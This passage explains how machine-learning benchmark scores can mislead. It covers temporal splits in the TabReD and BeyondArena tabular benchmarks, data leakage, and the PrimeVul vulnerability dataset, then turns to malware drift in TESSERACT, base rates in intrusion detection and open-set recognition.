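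The academic tables also had few features, with medians ranging from 10 to 23 across five earlier benchmarks. Rubachev and colleagues therefore built TabReD, a benchmark of eight industrial datasets that all use temporal splits and have a median of 261 features. Four come from competitions on the website Kaggle, with features prepared as successful competitors had prepared them. The other four come from working systems at a large technology company.

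| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Rows used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank Housing | Sale price of a property | 387 | 20,000 |
| Homesite Insurance | Whether a customer buys a policy | 296 | 224,000 |
| Ecom Offers | Whether a shopper redeems an offer | 119 | 106,000 |
| HomeCredit Default | Whether a borrower defaults | 696 | 381,000 |
| Cooking Time | Time to prepare a restaurant order | 195 | 228,000 |
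| Delivery ETA | Arrival time of a grocery order | 225 | 224,000 |
| Maps Routing | Travel time by car | 1,026 | 192,000 |
| Weather | Temperature | 98 | 605,000 |

The TabReD paper compares 18 methods, tuning nearly all of them on each dataset and averaging the results over 15 random seeds. Several recent techniques had outperformed a plain neural network on an older benchmark, but only some of them kept that advantage on TabReD.

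| Method | Average rank on TabReD (lower is better) | Still better than the plain network? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of networks with number embeddings | 2.4 | Yes |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | Yes |
| One network with number embeddings | 3.8 | Yes |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 4.1 | Yes |
| Plain network | 5.0 | – |
| ModernNCA (retrieval) | 5.6 | No |
| TabR (retrieval) | 6.0 | No |
| Long training on altered copies of the data | 6.0 | No |
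| The same, plus reconstructing the original data | 6.8 | No |

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Number embeddings turn each number into a list of values before the network processes it. Retrieval methods look up similar training rows when making a prediction. Trompt, a more elaborate network that had done well on an academic benchmark, ranked 5.4, behind the plain network.

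Many of the differences behind these ranks were small. On Cooking Time, the worst of the 18 methods had an error only 1.6% higher than the best. But the choice of method sometimes mattered a lot. On HomeCredit Default, long training with reconstruction had an AUC of 0.745, compared with 0.855 for the plain network.

Rubachev and colleagues suggest two reasons why retrieval did poorly. One is that noisy and overlapping features make it harder to find the right neighbours. If 5 of 261 equally scaled features matter, they contribute only about 2% of the squared distance between two typical rows. TabR and ModernNCA learn their own measure of similarity, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The other is that old rows become less useful for prediction as conditions change. Chance correlations are a less likely explanation, because these tables have so many rows. Even for Sberbank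 Housing, the smallest, the largest chance correlation given by the formula is only 0.024.

One experiment isolated the effect of time by testing four methods on three temporal splits and three random splits of the same size. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was larger on the random splits for six of the eight datasets. TabR beat the plain network on Cooking Time and Homesite Insurance under random splits but lost to it in the main temporal test. A developer who used a random split to choose between these methods could therefore have picked the wrong one for future data. The experiment changed only the split, so it does not measure how much the number of features contributed.

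### Where to place the validation data in time

Part of TabReD's ranking depended on which months the models trained on. TabReD used the oldest data for training, later data for validation and the newest data for testing. The most recent data available before deployment was therefore used only to select a version of each model, not to train it.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same test data and changed only how they divided the earlier data. Dividing it at random between training and validation improved performance by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods, and every method gained. The test data still came from a later period, so this result is consistent with the case for temporal tests.

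They then varied the timing in controlled steps, using three methods. Training on data right up to the test period improved performance by 1.62% on average, and by 2.19% for ModernNCA. Performance improved by another 0.59% when the time gap between the training and validation data was about the same as the gap between the training and test data. Taking the validation data from before the training period instead of after it lowered performance by 0.91%, which is less than the gain from training on the newest data.

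These results led Cai and Ye to a new temporal split, which trains on the newest data and validates on older data. It improved performance by 2.18%, about as much as the random division did, but its scores varied less. Compared with TabReD's original split, the standard deviation of the scores rose by 17% with the new split and by 154% with the random division.

Of the two retrieval methods, only ModernNCA did better with the improved splits. With the random split, it had the fourth-best average rank of the 11 methods, well ahead of the plain network. TabR was eighth, almost level with the plain network, and fell slightly behind it with the new temporal split. TabReD's warning about retrieval therefore still applies to TabR, but for ModernNCA it depended heavily on the benchmark's original split.

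Cai and Ye also tested ways of using the timestamp as a feature. Developers often discard it, and in these tests a simple encoding did slightly worse than leaving it out. Splitting the timestamp into year, month, day, hour, minute and second lowered performance by an average of 0.39% across three methods. One weakness of such an encoding is that 23:00 and midnight are an hour apart but have the hour values 23 and 0. Pairs of periodic functions avoid this:

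$$\left[\sin\frac{2\pi k t}{T},\ \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the time, $T$ is the length of a cycle, such as a day or a year, and higher values of $k$ capture finer patterns within the cycle. Passing these values through a small trainable layer raised performance by 0.54% on average. The plain network improved by 1.31% and ModernNCA by 0.30%, while a network that already had number embeddings improved by only 0.01%.

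### BeyondArena and the choice of split

TabReD covers only large industrial tables with temporal splits. *Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a much broader benchmark of 142 datasets, chosen from 1,128 and ranging from 155 rows to more than a million. It uses random splits for 103 datasets, temporal splits for 21 and grouped splits for 18.

The right split for a dataset depends on how people will use the model. *Beyond IID* gives the example of card fraud. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens needs to test on later transactions. Existing benchmarks can also split the same data differently. TabReD splits Homesite Insurance by time, while BeyondArena splits it at random.

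To find out how much a wrong split matters, the researchers replaced grouped splits with random ones on two datasets and compared how six models ranked under each. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means one pair in five is in the opposite order.

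On a dataset about the running times of programs that solve logic problems, tau was 0.49, so about a quarter of the pairs of models swapped order. On *musk*, where the task is to predict whether a molecule is a musk, tau was 0.60. The dataset's rows describe different shapes of the same molecules, and under a random split almost every model had an error of zero. The order of nearly perfect models means little, so the more serious problem was that the test had become trivial. Two datasets are too few to show how often a wrong split reorders models.

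### Features, time or size?

BeyondArena compares 11 models: one linear model, five methods based on decision trees, two neural networks and three tabular foundation models. Developers train a tabular foundation model on many other tables in advance. A user then gives it labelled rows and new, unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels without further training.

After tuning and ensembling, the neural network RealMLP had the best average rank overall. The foundation models did best on random splits and on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. On half of the datasets, a foundation model significantly outperformed every other kind of model. But as a group, the foundation models trailed on tables with temporal splits, grouped splits, many columns, many categories or many rows. At first sight, this suggests that foundation models perform poorly on the feature-rich, changing data that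 TabReD emphasises.

However, these properties often occur together. Of the temporal datasets, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. So did 35% of the tables with more than 100 columns, compared with 4% of the narrower ones. Two of the foundation models did not run on the largest tables, so the researchers substituted the scores of an untuned random forest, which affected those models' averages.

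The researchers therefore used a regression to separate the properties. For each dataset, they took the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries, leaving out the filled-in scores and adding a newer foundation model, TabPFN-3. The table shows how many places worse that rank was when a dataset had each property.

| Property of the dataset | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, other properties held constant | 95% confidence interval |
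|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 to 8.7 |
| A column with more than 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 | −2.8 to 3.1 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 to 1.1 |

Only size and grouped splits remained significant. Having many columns made almost no difference, and the interval rules out a loss of more than about one place. The estimate for temporal splits is also close to zero but less certain, since a loss of three places would still fit the data. Grouped splits remained a weakness even among tables with at most 100,000 rows, where the loss was 5.6 places.

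This is good evidence against the simple explanation that foundation models lose to older methods because of extra features or the passage of time. TabReD can't separate these factors, because its datasets combine many features with temporal splits and, mostly, many rows. BeyondArena also includes all eight TabReD datasets, so the two benchmarks are not independent. The regression concerns only the models' ranks, so these results don't show that time or extra features are harmless. Every model could lose ten points of accuracy on later data without any change in rank.

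Several of the researchers have declared interests in the outcome. Some helped to create models in the comparison (RealMLP, TabPFN-2.6, TabPFN-3 or TabICLv2), and four are affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models. The finding that such models do badly on large and grouped data is against the company's interest, but the finding that feature count and time don't matter favours it. The researchers have published their code and data, so others can repeat the analysis.

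In another of their comparisons, however, foundation models led on 49 datasets from TabArena, an earlier benchmark, but lost to RealMLP on 20 new datasets that met nearly the same selection criteria. The researchers attribute this to the new tables, which were often larger and wider and had more categories. The pattern would be similar if developers had used TabArena to improve their models, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

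### Which preprocessing choices changed the rankings

The researchers also changed individual steps of BeyondArena's procedure and measured how far the rankings moved.

| Change | Models compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Leave in the group number (each row has its own label) | 7 | 0.43 |
| Remove summaries of each group (each group has one label) | 7 | 0.81 |
| Adjust predicted probabilities after training | 11 | 0.85 |
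| Use a different encoder for long texts | 3 | 0.89 |
| Use a different validation scheme for tiny tables | 4 | 0.93 |
| Use a different encoder for short texts | 3 | 1.00 |
| Use random validation splits for temporal and grouped data | 3 | 1.00 |

A single identifier column caused by far the largest change. In some grouped datasets, each row has its own label to predict, such as the outcome for each patient at a new hospital. BeyondArena normally deletes the group number from these tables so that models can't learn rules about particular groups. When the researchers left it in, more than a quarter of the model pairs swapped places in the ranking. Five of the seven models did better without the number, but TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when the researchers turned off the preprocessing for grouped data. They conclude that BeyondArena's standard procedure understates that model's performance.

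Other grouped datasets have one label per group. For example, a group may be a series of one customer's records, and the label may be whether that customer will default. BeyondArena replaces the group number in these tables with 50 summary features, such as averages and most recent values. Removing these features changed the rankings much less.

The high values of tau at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because three of those tests used only a linear model and two tree-based methods. Models that differ so much may keep their order under almost any preprocessing. The order can also stay stable while accuracy falls. For long texts, an older encoder based on word counts beat BeyondArena's language-model encoder in 94% of comparisons, yet the ranking hardly changed. The choice of encoder would therefore matter to a company using one of the models, even though a researcher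 comparing methods could ignore it.

Temporal and grouped validation generally worked better than random validation in BeyondArena, but Cai and Ye got better results with random validation data than with TabReD's temporal split. The difference probably comes from the training data. BeyondArena divides the training period into intervals, holds out each in turn and averages the resulting models, so most of them train on the newest interval. TabReD kept its newest pre-test data out of training altogether.

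*Beyond IID* recommends that developers search over preprocessing choices for grouped and text data, as they already do over hyperparameters. Each model could then use the preprocessing that suits it, but searching more configurations raises the risk of overtuning on small tables.

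## Data leakage and what stricter tests reveal

A benchmark score can be too high even if the data in deployment look exactly like the benchmark's. The usual cause is leakage, which means the training data or the inputs contain information that would not be available when people use the system. TabReD found leaks in 11 of the 100 academic tabular datasets it checked, and other fields have similar problems. Stricter tests remove leaks, but they often change several other things, so it can be hard to tell why a score fell.

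### Common leaks

One leak comes from preprocessing the data before splitting them into training and test sets. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. To balance the classes, an analyst copies each sick patient's row until it appears 19 times, then moves a random fifth of the rows into the test set. Almost every sick patient in the test set also appears in the training set, so a model can identify them by memorizing rows.

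Choosing features before the split has a similar effect. If an analyst picks an irrelevant feature because it happens to correlate with the label across all the rows, the correlation will look about as strong in the test rows, although the true correlation is zero. The remedy in both cases is to split first and fit every later step on the training rows alone.

Duplicates can also cross the split without anyone having made them deliberately. If a model is right on 70% of new cases, and 20% of the test cases are copies of training cases that it always gets right, its test accuracy is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%. (Language-model tests have the same problem when their questions appear in the training text.)

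Splitting dated records at random lets a model train on records that are later than the ones it is tested on. For example, a programmer might make the same mistake in three functions and correct all three on the same day. If two of the functions are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the model can learn about the mistake from the corrections. In real use, it would have to find the mistake before anyone had corrected it.

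The same person or machine can appear in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that used tissue images to predict gene mutations in new patients. The two sets contained different images of the same patients, so a model could score well by recognising a patient.

Finally, a feature can be a proxy for the label. Another study they cite predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. Epic's first sepsis model, which used antibiotics as an input, was a subtler case.

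Finding a possible leak doesn't prove that it raised a score. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, examined a benchmark that tests how well recommender programs predict which AI models and datasets a user will like. The benchmark's stored like counts date from when its creators collected the data, so they may include the likes that the programs have to predict. The counts correlated more strongly with the test likes (0.80) than the training likes did (0.71). But when Podstawski added the counts to one recommender, its results did not improve.

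### How a leak differs from a shift

Leakage and distribution shift both make a published score higher than the accuracy users get, but they enter the gap in different places. Let $\hat{R}_B$ be the published test error, and $\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_B]$ its average over many repetitions of the same test procedure. Then

$$R_D - \hat{R}_B = \underbrace{R_D - R_B}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{R_B - \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_B]}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\hat{R}_B] - \hat{R}_B}_{\text{chance}}$$

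A larger test set reduces sampling error but not the effects of leakage or shift. If a system has an error of 10% on a large test, 18% on fresh cases from the benchmark's own source, and 25% in deployment, then leakage accounts for 8 points of the gap and shift for 7.

The 10% figure was wrong even for the benchmark's own distribution, whereas the 18% figure was correct for the data the researchers tested and became wrong when the data changed. A developer can distinguish these two problems by freezing the system and scoring it on new cases collected from the original source by the original procedure. If accuracy falls on those cases, the published score was wrong, and collecting data from more places would be the wrong remedy. If accuracy holds on them but falls in deployment, the cause is a shift in the data.

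### Kapoor and Narayanan's survey

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for papers that had reported errors of this kind. They found 22 such papers from 17 fields, which together identified leakage in 294 studies. They sort the leaks into eight types:

- The training and test data are not properly separated. Researchers may have no test set at all, preprocess all the data together, select features on all the data, or leave duplicates on both sides.
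- The model uses a feature it should not have, such as a stand-in for the label.
- The test set does not come from the distribution that the scientific claim is about. It may contain data from before the training period, cases that depend on the training cases, or a biased sample.

The last group overlaps with distribution shift. For instance, Kapoor and Narayanan include the pneumonia model that did worse at a new hospital, although its scores at the original hospitals could be correct.

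By May 2024, the running list of affected studies on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields, including 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal prediction and 11 of 58 in a review of software engineering. These numbers don't measure how common leakage is in science, because the list covers only fields in which someone had found errors. They also depend on what counts as an error. An earlier version of the survey with the same title (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counted all 62 papers from one radiology review, while the running list counts 16 of them. Most reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, so they will have missed some leaks.

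Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code in one field, the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models, such as random forests, predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted inputs. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leaks, and they were the only four that claimed complex models performed better.

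In three of the four studies, the leak came from imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates based on the rest of the data. One team imputed the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused an imputed dataset. The fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three cases. In the remaining case, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

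Leakage had therefore changed the ranking of the methods as well as their apparent performance. It affected the simple models too, but the complex ones could fit the false patterns more closely. All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and according to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers.

Nine of the 12 papers also reported no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of the nine tested on only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

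### PrimeVul and software vulnerabilities

Scores in software vulnerability detection can fall sharply when researchers clean up a benchmark. In this task, a model reads one function from a program and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. BigVul, a popular dataset for this task, collects code changes that fixed a flaw and labels the old version of every changed function as vulnerable. But programmers often edit harmless functions in the same change, and an earlier manual check found that only 25% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels were correct.

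In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set were copies of functions in its training set. In another dataset, CVEFixes, the figure was 18.9%. Some of BigVul's copies had opposite labels, which would make a model worse rather than inflate its score. Random splits had also separated functions that programmers had corrected together, putting some in the training set and others in the test set.

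Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. They labeled a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed no other function or if a public vulnerability database identified it. In samples of 50, the labels from these two rules were correct 86% and 92% of the time, respectively. They also removed duplicates, kept functions from the same code change in the same split, trained on the oldest 80% of the data, and tested on the newest 10%.

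They then tested five language models for code. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, which scored highest on BigVul. Recall is calculated from the vulnerable functions that have a corrected version in the dataset.

| Trained on → tested on | F1 | Recall | Recall with at most 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul → BigVul | 68.26% | 77.2% | 30.9% |
| BigVul → PrimeVul | 3.09% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
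| PrimeVul → PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The other four models followed the same pattern. The collapse did not show up in accuracy. StarCoder2's accuracy rose from 96.20% to 97.09% when the BigVul-trained model was tested on PrimeVul. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, so a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 97.3%.

Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the duplicates and the split together, so their results don't isolate the effect of each change. But retraining on PrimeVul recovered 15 of the 65 lost F1 points, so part of the drop came from training on BigVul. The lower share of vulnerable functions can reduce precision, but it can't explain why recall fell from 77% to 2%.

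Exact copies can't explain much of the fall either. Even if StarCoder2 caught every copied function in BigVul, its recall on the rest would be about 74%. Near-copies and functions from the same code change may have helped it more, but Ding and colleagues did not measure that.

The labels probably mattered a great deal. StarCoder2 flagged 77% of the functions that BigVul labels vulnerable. If only 25% of those labels are right, at least two thirds of the functions it appeared to flag correctly had no flaw of their own. It had learned to predict BigVul's labels, which is a different task from finding vulnerabilities. Part of the 68% could have been reproduced on a fresh sample labelled in the same way, and that part would be due to what the benchmark measures rather than to leakage. To measure each cause, researchers would have to correct the labels, remove the copies and change the split one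 at a time, retraining the model after each step.

### What newer models score on pairs

PrimeVul also has a harder test that pairs each vulnerable function with its corrected version. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the corrected one. In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs right with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 22.70% for random guessing.

Later models have not done much better when they see only the function. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on 200 PrimeVul pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of the pairs right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 17%.

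These models score below a coin toss because they usually give both versions the same answer. A program that flags each function independently with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right and the same share backwards, which is 25% each when $p$ is one half. The larger models rarely get a pair backwards. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and 1.9% backwards, while Qwen3-8B got 20.7% right and 11.2% backwards. When the models distinguished the two versions, Opus 4.8 was right about nine times in ten and Qwen3-8B about two times in three.

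F1 is a poor measure on the paired test. As *AEGIS* (2026) points out, half of the functions are vulnerable, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models on the 1,000 pairs, also 0.67, and it flagged both functions in 82% of the pairs. An F1 from this test therefore can't be compared with StarCoder2's 18% on the full test set, where vulnerable functions are rare.

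More elaborate systems do better but are still unreliable. *VulTriage* (2026), which gives a language model extra information about the code and known types of flaw, got 147 of 435 pairs right (34%) but raised false alarms on 54% of the corrected functions. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) re-tested systems that look up information about known vulnerabilities. Of 31 published studies, only six came with a complete set-up that others could run. The systems' reported performance did not carry over to PrimeVul with openly available models. Even when the researchers supplied the right background knowledge, pairwise accuracy was only 0.51.

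One reason may be that the task leaves out necessary information. Whether a function is safe can depend on whether another part of the program has already checked its inputs, and Ding and colleagues suggest that some functions may be impossible to judge alone. But the function's text contains some clues. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the corrected one in 78% of pairs of equal length. The classifier relied partly on the kind of code that corrections add, which may be another shortcut.

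These scores don't measure how well a model can find flaws when it can read and run the whole program. The seven models are also older than the best ones of late 2026.

### TESSERACT and malware over time

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) separates two of the changes that a stricter test makes in malware detection. It uses 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is close to most estimates for Android as a whole. It tests two well-known detectors. Drebin applies a linear classifier to features extracted from an app's code, and MaMaDroid applies a random forest to patterns in how parts of the app call one another. The table shows F1 under four ways of choosing the training and test apps.

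| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random division of all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs. Splitting a dataset at random puts members of nearly every family in the training set, whereas a detector in use keeps encountering new families. If the malicious and harmless apps come from different periods, a detector can also tell them apart by which Android functions existed at the time.

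The share of malware in the test data matters as much as the data's time order. Suppose a detector catches 60% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 10% of the apps are malicious, its precision is 57% and its F1 is 0.59. If 90% are malicious, the same detector has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.75. The MaMaDroid team reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the correct time order, so the unrealistic mix hid almost all the effect of time.

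They also scored each detector month by month, without retraining it after 2014. To summarise the decline, they define the area under time (AUT). If $f_k$ is the F1 in month $k$ and there are $N$ months,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k + f_{k+1}}{2}$$

A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.7 every month. The measure makes detectors easy to compare, but a buyer would still want to see the monthly scores.

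Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. Drebin was ahead of the network for the first few months and then fell behind. MaMaDroid came last, even though its best score in the original papers was the highest of the three.

The network's advantage did not last in a longer study. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and again trained only on those from 2014. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 with a random split to 0.47 with the correct time order, while the network's fell from 0.84 to 0.36. The two studies used different samples and numbers of features, so the longer period may not be the only reason the ranking changed.

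Unrealistic tests can also give lower scores. In the longer study, Drebin scored 0.30 when malicious and harmless apps came from different periods, which was lower than its score in the realistic test.

### When a strict split is too strict

Drebin's 0.91 is misleading as a forecast, but it can be the right figure for another use. Suppose an app store has a backlog of apps from 2014 to 2016, experts have labelled a random sample, and the store wants a detector to label the rest. The unlabelled apps come from the same years and mostly the same families as the labelled ones, so a random split matches the task. The temporal split's 0.58 would understate the detector's performance by about 33 points.

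Kapoor and Narayanan make the same exception for repeated data from one person. Having a patient's records in both the training and test sets is a leak if the claim is about new patients. But if a device will monitor patients whose earlier records it has learned from, holding out whole patients makes the test harder than the task the device will face. The model should still be trained on each patient's earlier records and tested on later ones, since the device will not have the later records when it makes its predictions.

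A temporal test can also be too strict if it assumes that nobody will update the model. Pendlebury and colleagues' two-year figures are for detectors trained once, on data from 2014. For a company that retrains every few months, the results from the first months are more relevant than the two-year average, and Drebin outperformed the neural network in those months.

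## Rare events and unknown classes: intrusion detection

An intrusion detector monitors a computer network or a single machine and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so the detector encounters kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Attacks are also a tiny share of the events on a real network, whereas many benchmarks contain nearly as many attacks as harmless events. Both differences can make a detector look far more useful on a benchmark than it is in deployment.

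### Precision when attacks are rare

Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. Let $r$ be recall and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Out of $N$ events, $\pi N$ are attacks, and the detector catches $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ events are harmless, and it flags $a(1-\pi)N$ of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives precision, and $N$ cancels:

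$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 53 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 2,600 |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would account for 20 of them. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% would be right.

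Recall affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 67% to 58%. Half of the alarms are correct when $a = r\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $a$ is the false-alarm rate, $r$ is recall and $\pi$ is the base rate, so the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

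The figure of two intrusions a day was a guess, and the base rate depends on what counts as one event. An intruder who uses a stolen password for a week leaves traces in far more than ten records. But Axelsson cites studies of power stations and paper mills suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The base-rate fallacy persists in recent work. *From Detection to Response* (2026) describes recall above 95% and a false alarm rate below 5% as critical for preventing "alert fatigue" in security teams. If one event in a thousand were an attack, a detector at those limits would raise about 53 false alarms for each correct one.

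Even a false-alarm rate under 1% can be too high on a busy network. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tests a neural network that detects floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a system. It was 99.56% accurate on data in which a third of the cases were attacks, and its false-alarm rate was 0.56%. The researchers' test network carried 340 flows a second (a flow is a summary of one connection). If all that traffic were harmless and the detector judged every flow, it would raise about two false alarms a second, or about 160,000 a day.

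Base rates can differ this much even within one benchmark. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) examines a benchmark in which attacks make up 86% of the flows in recordings of one attack type and 0.12% in recordings of another. The detector in the table above would have 99% precision on the first set and 2% on the second.

A low base rate can also change which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images. One combines several models and looked better on the main test, but its false-alarm rate is 9.4 times the other's. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combined detector's precision would be 13% and the other's 57%. A low base rate also reduces the precision of detectors of hijacked AI agents. One in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUC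 of 0.879 but raised 12 false alerts for each true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

### The score for flagging everything

An alarm raised at random is right as often as attacks occur, so its expected precision is $\pi$. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) therefore divides a detector's precision by this share to see how much better than chance it is. F1 needs a similar reference point. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

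$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

A program that flags every event as an attack gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the events are attacks and 0.18 when a tenth are. The first case has the same balance as PrimeVul's pairs, where half of the code samples are vulnerable. A detector with a lower F1 than this program on the same data is worse by that measure than flagging everything.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained three kinds of model on one dataset, UNSW-NB15, and tested them on another, TON_IoT. A random forest's accuracy fell from 95% to 38%. Logistic regression seemed to transfer much better, with an accuracy of 77.8% and an F1 of 0.875.

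However, judging by the published scores, 77.9% of the TON_IoT records are attacks. Flagging every record as an attack would give an accuracy of 77.9% and an F1 of 0.876. Logistic regression, with a recall of 99.8%, flagged almost every record. When the three models were trained on TON_IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15 instead, the best reached an F1 of 0.53, compared with about 0.78 for flagging everything.

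The new network, the smaller set of features, or both could have caused these losses. The models could use all of a dataset's features when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but only the seven shared features in the transfer tests. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to report same-dataset scores using only those seven features.

### Why a classifier misnames a new class

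Many systems do more than separate attacks from harmless traffic: they also name the kind of attack, or the device or application that sent the traffic. A neural network for such a task usually computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes in its training data. It then converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

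These probabilities always add up to 1, so the network has to divide them among the classes it knows, even when the input belongs to none of them. This can be a serious problem in security. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) considers systems that recognise devices by small differences in their radio signals. A closed-set system would identify an intruder's device as the legitimate device it most resembled, and let it in.

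An open-set system can answer "unknown" instead. It computes a familiarity score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the class with the highest } p_k & \text{if } S(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } S(x) < \tau \end{cases}$$

The usual choice for $S(x)$ is the highest softmax probability, on the assumption that it will be lower for unfamiliar inputs. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10, 6 and 6 give the same top probability, 96%, as logits of 4, 0 and 0. If unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller logits, the largest logit is a better score, because it is 10 in the first case and 4 in the second. A third option is to measure how far an input lies from typical examples of each known class.

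Developers usually have no examples of the unknown classes, so they set $\tau$ using known ones. *From Flows to Functions* (2025) identifies household and office devices by the network services they use. It measures how closely each known device matches its own earlier traffic over 26 periods of eight days, and sets $\tau$ three standard deviations below the average match.

A threshold set this way limits how many known cases the system rejects, but not how many unknown cases it accepts. *FLINT* (2026) describes a system that infers, from 5G radio activity, which of three methods a group of devices is using to train a shared AI model. The researchers set the threshold to keep about 90% of known cases. The system then rejected only 11% of unknown cases, so it was hardly more likely to reject an unknown case than a known one. Its F1 of 0.91 on the known classes did not reveal this problem.

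### Do better classifiers also reject better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that image classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones, although specialising in the known classes might be expected to have the opposite effect. They trained three methods on some of the classes in standard datasets and held back the rest as unknowns. They measured rejection by AUC, which here is how well the familiarity score separates known classes from unknown ones. Accuracy on the known classes and AUC had a correlation of 0.95.

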